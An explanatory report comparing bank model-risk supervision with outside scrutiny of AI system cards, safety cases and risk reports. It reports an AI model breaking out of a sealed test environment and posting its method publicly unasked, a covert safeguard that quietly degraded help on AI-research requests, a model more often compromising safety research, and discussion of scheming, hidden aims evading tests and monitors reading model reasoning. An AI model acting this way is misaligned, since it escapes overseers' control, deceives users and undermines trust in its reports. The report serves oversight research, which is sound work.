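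In a brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues wrote that the total credit risk of banks had risen, contrary to the reform's purpose, and argued for simpler and more transparent rules. But under a simple rule that requires the same capital for every company loan, a bank earns more on that capital by lending to riskier companies. Regulators have since settled on a compromise called the output floor. Under the final version of the Basel III rules, a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The floor limits the damage from an optimistic model even if no examiner has found the fault. The European Union is phasing it in until 2030.

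### Running every model on the same portfolio

To look for models that underestimate risk, supervisors can have many banks estimate the risk of the same loans or trades, a method called benchmarking. A bank that reports less risk than another may have safer customers, but that can't explain a difference between their estimates for an identical portfolio.

Suppose five banks estimate the chance that the same company will default within a year, and their answers are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.3 percent. An examiner who doesn't know the right answer can still see that the fifth bank is the one to question first. That bank may have a good reason for its low estimate, such as better data on the company's industry. The comparison takes examiners relatively little time, because the banks do most of the calculations.

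The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts the international rules, compared the risk estimates of 32 large banks in a study it published in 2013. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky they were. In the extreme case, these differences alone could have led two banks with identical assets and capital to report capital ratios of 8 and 12 percent, against a benchmark of 10 percent. Most of the banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark. European law now requires supervisors to make such comparisons every year, and the European Banking Authority publishes the results.

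Benchmarking can't reveal an error that all banks share. If every German bank had understated defaults by the same amount, their estimates would have agreed perfectly. Only a comparison with actual defaults would expose the error, and for borrowers who hardly ever default, such as governments and big companies, it can take decades to collect enough cases. Banks also know which portfolios are in the test, so they could take more care with those than with the rest of their lending.

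### Europe's review of internal models

When the European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014, it inherited models that national authorities had approved under differing standards. In 2016 it began the Targeted Review of Internal Models to check whether the models complied with the rules and gave comparable results. Between 2017 and 2019, teams from the ECB and the national authorities carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks.

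The teams examined banks' data and calculations as well as the documentation, much as FDA statisticians reanalyze patient records. For a credit model, a team can check whether the bank's files include all past defaults, since leaving some out would lower every estimate that depends on them. Someone who read only the documentation couldn't tell that any were missing.

The ECB's final report, published in April 2021, listed more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation. Most banks could keep using their models, but the ECB ordered them to fix the faults and in many cases to hold more capital in the meantime. As a result, risk-weighted assets under the investigated models rose by about 12 percent, or €275 billion. At the minimum total capital requirement of 8 percent, that corresponds to €22 billion of extra capital.

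All of these models had already passed a supervisor's review, so the number of findings suggests that the earlier reviews missed a great deal. But some findings probably reflect a change of standard rather than a missed mistake, because the ECB was also replacing differing national interpretations of the rules with a single one. The total also combines serious errors with minor gaps, and it omits the faults that the ECB's own teams missed. The effect on capital is better evidence that the review mattered, because a bank can resolve a finding about documentation by rewriting the document, but it needs money to meet a higher capital requirement.

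The review took about five years and concentrated on the models that mattered most for banks' capital. No agency could do this for every model each year. But the ECB could act on its findings before a bank lost money, because a bank may use its own model for capital purposes only while the supervisor permits it. The OCC's examiners could have asked the same kind of questions at JPMorgan, but their routine did not require them to.

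### The American rules since 2026

US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, keeps the idea of effective challenge. The people who carry it out should still have expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The new text is much less specific about what banks should do.

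| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and risk warrant |
| List of all models | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |

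The biggest change is that the Federal Reserve now states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. Examiners may still act if poor management of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. They can therefore object to a dangerous model, but they can no longer object solely because an annual review is missing. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had many findings but struggled to turn them into action. Under the new guidance, examiners may make fewer findings.

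A reasonable argument for the change is that validators who must review a trivial model every year have less time for one that could make the bank fail. The three agencies want banks to concentrate on models that affect large portfolios or important decisions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not need to validate their models annually. The risk is that the bank itself decides which models matter. JPMorgan's investment office was supposed to invest spare deposits prudently, and few people outside it thought it could lose billions.

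The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count as a model because it applied statistical theory to market data. But a bank might now argue that some of the spreadsheets feeding such a model don't count.

The agencies have also been cutting staff. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that its supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026, to around 350 people. The regional Reserve Banks employ most of the examiners who visit banks, so the cut fell mainly on the people who set policy and coordinate the work. The FDIC planned in 2025 to cut its whole workforce by about a fifth. The Federal Reserve also told its examiners that autumn to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation. That could free them to check more models against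 results, but it could also make them slower to notice a weak validation team, since the weakness often appears first in the paperwork.

The new guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, and AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. The agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that uses a language model to help decide on loans must choose its own controls, but the guidance covers an older statistical model that does the same job. The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

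## System cards: how long they are and who examines them

Anthropic's system cards doubled in length in 11 months, while the median annual report of an American company took 17 years to double. The card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the earlier card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, had 244 pages, and the one for Claude Fable 5, published two months later, had 319. Anyone can read a system card, unlike a bank's model documentation, and most of the published examinations come from bloggers, journalists and a few research centers.

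### Pages per month

| Models | Date of card | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | at least 211 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring 2026 | 232 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | at least 193 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | more than 200 |

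Each figure marked "at least" is the page number of the last entry in that card's table of contents. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a card because they are the same model. Anthropic sells it to the public with extra safeguards and to selected partners with fewer.

The six cards from 2026 total about 1,400 pages over seven months, or 200 a month. Anthropic also published cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 in that time. Assuming 200 pages for each, the rate was about 257 pages a month. At 300 words a page and 240 words a minute, one person could read all of it once in a little over five hours a month. Ten developers publishing at the same rate would produce about 54 hours of reading a month, or 40 percent of one reviewer's working time.

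An office with paid staff could therefore read every card. But at 100 hours per card, checking Anthropic's eight cards alone would have taken 800 hours, most of one reviewer's working time over those seven months.

System cards don't always get longer. The Opus 5 card is about 126 pages shorter than Fable 5's, mostly because the alignment chapter shrank from 119 pages to 41. Anthropic says it may skip some of its most laborious studies for a model that is not its most capable. A shorter card may also be less repetitive, so the page count alone doesn't show whether readers have lost anything important.

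A reader who wants Anthropic's whole argument needs its Risk Reports as well as its system cards. The Risk Reports cover all its models and safeguards together, while each card explains how one new model changes the latest report's conclusions. Mythos Preview also came with a separate report on the risks of misalignment and a long technical post about hacking. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* covered 303 pages in all, which implies 59 beyond the card. The card for Fable 5.1 refers readers to a Risk Report from August 2026 whose public version is redacted.

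### How long readers have before release

Readers usually get no time to read a card before the model goes on sale. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and the card, which takes almost seven hours to read once, has the same date. Some evidence may come even later. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it had prepared a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work, but planned to publish it shortly after the launch.

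The company's own staff start using a model well before its card is published. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on February 24, after a 24-hour review of its alignment, and published the card 42 days later. Staff observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them. The card is a useful record of that period, but it was published too late for outsiders to use it to object at the time.

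### Seven pages out of 244

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a computer security blog, complained that the Mythos Preview card spends only seven of its 244 pages on the claim that the model is too dangerous to release. The card's contents list makes this easy to test. The table below uses the edition that Anthropic corrected a day after publication, which has 245 pages, including one that lists the changes.

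| Part of the card | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title, changes, abstract and contents | 9 | 4% |
| Introduction and release decision | 6 | 2% |
| Tests required by Anthropic's safety policy | 31 | 13% |
| Hacking | 7 | 3% |
| Alignment | 91 | 37% |
| The model's possible welfare | 39 | 16% |
| Benchmark scores | 15 | 6% |
| Staff impressions of the model | 20 | 8% |
| Appendix | 27 | 11% |

The count is right. The model's hacking skill was the main reason for holding it back, and the chapter on hacking has seven pages. With the passage on the release decision and the account of incidents that opens the alignment chapter, the total is about a dozen. The 31 pages of policy tests do little to explain the decision, because Anthropic noted that its policy had not required holding the model back and concluded from those tests that catastrophic risks remained low. Those pages also give the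 full definitions of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons twice within three pages.

But the other pages were useful to Anthropic's staff and partners, who were going to use the model and needed to know how it might misbehave. The alignment chapter led to advice against using the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

The content of the seven pages is a bigger problem than their length. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the hacking puzzles that Anthropic tried from a set called Cybench, but Anthropic considered the test too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known software flaw from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 67 percent.

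In the most striking result, Mythos Preview fully succeeded in turning Firefox crashes into working attacks in 72.4 percent of 250 trials. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and tested it on the browser's JavaScript engine without the browser's usual outer defenses. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* gives the 72.4 percent as the model's success rate at turning a Firefox bug into something really bad, compared with 1 percent for Opus 4.6.

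Nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, however, and when Anthropic removed those two, the rate fell to 4.4 percent. The 72 percent is therefore a poor measure of how many different flaws the model can exploit. Mythos Preview did find and use the best bugs far more reliably than earlier models, which matters because an attacker needs only one bug that works. Anthropic also reported that it still outperformed them without the two bugs. flyingpenguin went too far in concluding from the drop that the model was hardly better than older ones.

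Outside testers supplied some of the best evidence in the chapter. In their tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done, but it failed in a simulation of industrial control systems. Anthropic did not name the testers in the chapter, so readers with questions about the tests would not know whom to ask.

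### Evidence that readers can't see

The seven pages contain no figures for the ability that Anthropic described as decisive, which was finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's security researchers gave some of that evidence in the accompanying post, but withheld most of it because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers.

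This is a good reason to keep the details secret, but a weaker one for leaving basic statistics out of the card. flyingpenguin pointed out that the chapter doesn't include a count of the unknown flaws, a breakdown by severity or a rate of false alarms. Anthropic could probably have included all three without revealing where any flaw was. Its announcement elsewhere of "thousands" of serious flaws rested on only 198 manual reviews, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in the post.

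Some outsiders tried to check the claims. Anthropic had publicized a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE, a security startup, tested eight small, freely available models on that flaw, and all eight detected it. The result suggests that recognizing such a flaw doesn't take an exceptional model. But AISLE already knew which flaw to look for, and finding it in an operating system's millions of lines of code is much harder.

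In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the critic Gary Marcus credited Anthropic with restraint but quoted a friend's remark that governments need to be involved because outsiders cannot tell real concern from fear used as marketing. An official with access to the unpublished flaws could have settled much of the argument within days.

Readers are in an even worse position with the card's judgment about AI research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up progress so much that two years' worth happens in one. To look for signs of this, Anthropic combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks into a single index for about 300 models, then compared how fast its own best models had improved in two periods:

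*Slope ratio = recent rate of improvement ÷ earlier rate of improvement*

The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the recent period began. A ratio of 2 means that progress has doubled in speed, so most of this range is above the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration, and gave four reasons:

- The researchers behind the main advances said in interviews that AI had given them no significant help.
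- The ratio measures progress up to Mythos Preview, so the model itself can't have caused it.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on computing power, so Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two.
- Several early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated.

The argument is reasonable, and an outsider can follow each step but can check hardly any of it from the card. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and the card doesn't include the calculation that turns productivity into progress. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the advances are commercially and scientifically sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail. It held its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier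 model.

This problem is likely to grow as models exceed what their tests can measure. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the thresholds Anthropic once used to rule out dangerous research ability, so the company relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. Readers can't interview those employees to check the findings the way they can rerun a public benchmark.

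### Why specialists want long cards

Betteridge (2026), in *The worst of us*, praised the Mythos Preview card as "detailed, candid, and at points alarming", and complained that most AI companies' safety documents are technically compliant but deliberately uninformative. The Firefox result shows how detail can help critics, since flyingpenguin's most damaging number, the 4.4 percent, came from Anthropic's own card. A card half as long might well have included the 72 percent and left out the second experiment.

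Few people need to read a whole card. A security researcher can read seven pages, and a psychologist can read the 39 pages on welfare. FDA reviewers divide up a drug application in much the same way, but the FDA makes sure that somebody is responsible for every part.

Short cards have drawn criticism as well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The card was six pages long, and AI policy experts complained that it included too little information about safety testing. A reader could finish it in under ten minutes but would learn very little about whether Google's tests were any good.

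### What readers have caught

Outside readers had their clearest success within a day of the Fable 5 card's publication. In the card's introduction, Anthropic disclosed a new safeguard that would, without telling the user, make Claude less effective on requests about building advanced AI models. On June 10, Willison (2026) quoted the passage at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and credited another reader, Jonathon Ready, with highlighting it.

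AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". By that afternoon, Goldman (2026) was reporting in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had reversed course. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told Wired it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. The company made the safeguard visible, so such requests now trigger a switch to an older model. Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether.

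A few people with no official power read a document, objected, and changed how a widely used product works. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Anthropic had described the safeguard openly, around page 13, so nobody needed to test the model to discover it. The safeguard affected AI developers, who are also the people most likely to read a system card. A parent worried about a child's conversations with a chatbot has just as much at stake but is much less likely to open the document.

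People who read the cards more slowly have found less obvious faults. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because the results depended on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar limitations. Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data. But it left out some details about leaked data that its earlier cards had included, an omission readers could notice only by comparing the cards.

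Simula's most serious criticism was that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly, under reassuring headlines. Its main example is a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card's executive summary omits this finding and describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The section on the institute's alignment tests begins on page 129. The result belongs in the summary, even though a ratio of seven can look alarming when both rates are small.

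The criticism is less convincing for two of Simula's other examples. Anthropic's summary says that responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, two sentences after stating that the models perform much like earlier ones. Simula also found the model weaker against prompt injection, in which hidden text in a web page or email takes control of an AI system. The summary puts the model's scores on coding and computer use between those of two predecessors, so it is better than one and worse than the other.

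Simula studied the documents but did not test the models. Testing would have been nearly impossible when its analysis appeared, because Anthropic had shut both models down to comply with an emergency US export-control order. They later returned to service.

Even dedicated readers now skip parts of the cards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major releases, skipped whatever had not changed much since the previous three cards, explaining that with 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure'" at some point. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, also focuses on changes because the cards have become so frequent. Concentrating on changes is a sensible way to save time, and investors who compared annual reports this way would have learned a good deal. But an error in the first card may survive in every later one because nobody rereads the passage.

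### Corrections after publication

Anthropic lists corrections to a system card at the front of the card. The corrections to the Fable 5 card show which kinds of errors are found, though Anthropic doesn't record who found them.

| Date | Change | Could a careful reader have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Some charts labeled "Mythos" should have been labeled "Fable" | Possibly, by comparing charts and text |
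| June 11 | The model's best result on a business simulation came at "high" effort, not "max" | Only if the card's own figures showed it |
| June 11 | Description of the hidden safeguard replaced | Not an error, but a change of policy |
| June 25 | Alignment risk in the executive summary changed from "low" to "very low" | Yes, by comparing it with section 2.4 |
| June 25 | The description of how Anthropic graded a design test was wrong | No, not without records of the test |

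For 16 days the summary gave a different level of alignment risk from the chapter it summarized. The mistake made the model look slightly more dangerous than Anthropic believed, so it was hardly an attempt to hide risk. But the conclusion was one of the most important in the document, and it appeared on the third page. Anyone who read both passages closely could have spotted the contradiction.

The grading error was different in that a reader would have had no reason to suspect it. Anthropic had described an improved grading method for BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet use it. The description was clear and consistent with the rest of the card.

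Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card within a day. It removed a quotation attributed to the model that had come from Opus 4.6. It also updated the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had studied the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. None of the listed corrections to either card reversed a conclusion about safety. That may mean the conclusions were sound, or that nobody outside the company had the evidence to overturn one.

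Replacing a card's text can also make it harder to hold a company to what it said earlier. The introduction to the current Fable 5 card no longer contains the original description of the hidden safeguard, though the list of changes mentions it and a page in the welfare chapter discusses it. Willison's post preserves much of the original wording.

Researchers have used restatements to estimate how many accounting errors the SEC catches. Lists of corrections to system cards could eventually support similar estimates if developers recorded who found each error and how. At present, a short list could mean either that the developer was careful or that readers were inattentive.

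### Scoring cards for completeness

Researchers have also tried to check whether developers' documents contain the information a reader needs. The best-known attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies out of 100 on whether they disclose details such as the sources of their training data, the computing power they used and the results of their risk tests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though new questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

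A reporting standard called STREAM, published in 2025, is narrower. It covers tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons, and sets out what a developer should report about each test. The details include what danger the test is meant to measure, how many questions it has, how the developer graded the answers, how hard the developer tried to get the model to perform well, and how human experts scored. A specialist can use this information to judge whether a low score is reassuring, since a model may fail because it lacks the skill or because the testers gave it poor instructions and too little time.

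Completeness scores are easy to produce because a scorer only has to check whether an item is present, but this means they can't show whether the item is true. In the BenchCAD error, Anthropic's card explained a grading method that was not the one behind the published scores. A scorer would have given the card credit for explaining its grading method both before and after the correction.

Cybench had a similar problem. Anthropic found that its graders had marked some successful answers as failures, so earlier published results were too low. In a test of dangerous skills, understating a model's abilities is more worrying than overstating them. Such a grading mistake could lead a developer to understate them even if it reported the number of puzzles, the number of attempts and the scoring rule in full.

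Companies may also write their system cards to score well on an index. If the index gives a point for describing a safeguard, a company can earn it most easily by adding a paragraph, which lengthens the card without improving the safeguard. Standards such as STREAM are still worth having, because an evaluator needs to know how the developer ran a test to rerun it.

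## Outside reviews of AI safety cases and risk reports

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had spent several years preparing the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review of 2009 that the work had become a paper exercise. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway, and missed a fire hazard that a careful analysis would have found. He also criticized QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for accepting the work without checking it properly.

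Industries adopted safety cases after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because companies that only followed design rules had little reason to look for dangers the rules left out. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who think safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. A few groups have now examined AI developers' safety arguments in depth and described how they did it, so there is some evidence of what such a review requires and what it finds.

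### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Safety engineers often write a safety case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, and evidence is a record such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An invented case for a bank's chatbot might look like this:

- Claim: the chatbot cannot tell a stranger a customer's balance.
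  - Argument: it has no access to account records, and it can't reveal what it can't read.
    - Evidence: its permission settings.
    - Evidence: 500 test conversations in which it revealed no balance.

A reviewer searches the tree for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if justified, break a step in the case. For example, someone may have widened the chatbot's permissions since the tests, which would make the evidence out of date. Employees may paste account details into conversations, which would make the argument fail because the chatbot could read balances without access to the records. Or the claim may be too narrow, because a stranger could do as much damage with a customer's address. More tests of the same kind would not resolve the last two doubts.

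The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, another safeguard or a narrower claim. It can also accept the doubt as a remaining risk, but then it should estimate the risk and explain why it is tolerable.

### The review of DeepMind's case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It aimed to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reasoning has two premises:

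1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. The model lacks the stealth or lacks the awareness.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a reviewer has to challenge a premise. The reviewer could find a route to severe harm that requires less stealth or awareness than the argument assumes, or show that DeepMind's tests don't establish that the model lacks either.

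*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI evaluation and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They started with background reading on the method. Each member then read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Next, the team examined what the main claim covered, whether the logic held, and which decision the case supported.

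The team also modeled the whole system as 11 components, including the language model, its memory and tools, the monitors, and the people who supervise it. DeepMind's tests had covered only the language model. The team brainstormed ways harm could arise and worked through four of them. Members then divided the remaining work, which included checking the cited literature, weighing the test results and looking for counterexamples. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

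Each of the six team members gave about one day a week for three months, which is 624 hours in total at eight hours a day for thirteen weeks. The team's own estimate of about four person-months is 640 hours at 160 hours a month. If the DeepMind paper takes four hours to read, all six could have read it in a combined 24 hours, less than 4 percent of the total. But the team could test hardly any of the claims because they worked from published documents. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the team started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

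### What 640 hours found

DeepMind wrote that its safety case applied to internal deployment, but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. The main claim was that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but the paper's abstract had the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable".

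DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either. In a related paper, it had left the threshold for society to decide. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they chose more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers' most serious objection was to the premise about stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. DeepMind labeled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with no worked example, which they judged an intuitive analogy. They cited two cases of large losses that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone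 an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

These examples weaken the premise but don't refute it. Both events were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss is also less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. But DeepMind's main claim, as worded, covers severe harm of any kind, so DeepMind would have to narrow the claim or find better support for the premise.

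To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely those results would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

*Likelihood ratio = chance of these results if the model lacks the ability ÷ chance of these results if it has the ability*

In an invented example, a model without the ability does badly on the tests 95 percent of the time, and a model with the ability still does badly 50 percent of the time because the tests are narrow. A bad result is then 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks the ability. Someone who started with an even chance that the model lacked it should now put that chance at 66 percent, which is not much reassurance about a severe harm. Barrett and colleagues considered such probabilities too subjective to publish, so they gave their verdict in words. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's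 tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The two members who did this exercise found that it improved their thinking but its results were not directly useful.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, take the objection further, arguing that a model that successfully hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model without that aim. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the test provides no evidence about whether the model has the aim. They accept that behavioral tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as a limit on one skill. For hidden aims, they want reviewers to examine a model's internal activity as well. In one experiment they cite, a method of this kind caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but it required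 access that outside reviewers rarely get.

DeepMind expected its safety case to remain valid for the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that the case depended on the model being bad at planning and awareness of context, which developers are always trying to improve because they make a model more useful. They wanted DeepMind to specify in advance which test results would invalidate the case.

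### Missing information

The team spent much of its time reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had. The paper did not describe the complete system, list the teams that would use the model, explain how people would supervise it, or include a formal hazard analysis. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself, but had not estimated how large the remaining risks were or explained why they were acceptable.

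The team noticed many of the problems on the first reading, at least once it pooled its notes, and the most experienced members noticed the most. Barrett and colleagues wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before continuing. The FDA does something similar when it refuses to file an incomplete drug application. An overseer with that power could have saved much of the 640 hours.

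The early discoveries also make it harder to know how much the formal method contributed. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on the review, helped invent the method, and no second team examined the same case without it. Still, its structure probably helped turn vague doubts into arguments DeepMind could answer.

The team judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They called the case unusually explicit for a public safety document and praised DeepMind for releasing its tests. A developer that had published less would have given them less to criticize. Their review appeared about 13 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, too late to influence the decision to release it.

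### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, has had much better access. Its first review of this kind was of a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models that contribute to a later catastrophe. The work took from August 20 to late October 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and answers to METR's questions. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

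One of METR's follow-up questions exposed an error. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble. Training that penalizes a model for what it writes there may make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first told METR that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have discovered the error from the report's text, and Anthropic itself doesn't seem to have known about it.

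METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence that the answers are accurate, and outsiders cannot see the answers to check them.

An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic's revisions, the final review raised 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It still thought Anthropic was too confident both that the model had not recognized the alignment tests as tests and that any bad intentions would appear in the model's written reasoning.

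The next review covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and took about three weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR five passages it had withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant and six minor issues.

METR could have made some of its remaining objections without special access. One concerned a survey of 16 employees on which Anthropic based its judgment that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher. METR pointed out that, according to Anthropic's system card, five of them first answered that such a replacement was likely or already possible, then changed their answers when the company followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them.

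Other judgments depended on what Anthropic told METR privately. Anthropic had made methodological mistakes in a test of whether the model could complete side tasks unnoticed, and the model probably performed worse than the published score indicated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undiscovered errors.

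METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer can't have it before a release.

A review can also become outdated quickly. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), METR again questioned Anthropic's use of staff surveys and objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview a month before it was published.

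### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

Readers of the Mythos Preview card could not check Anthropic's judgment that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's progress. METR examined a later version of that judgment in autumn 2026. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain judgment, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

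METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold is meant to make the company prepare before the risk becomes high.

The public has to take much of these outside reviews on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and identify which ones depended on redacted evidence.

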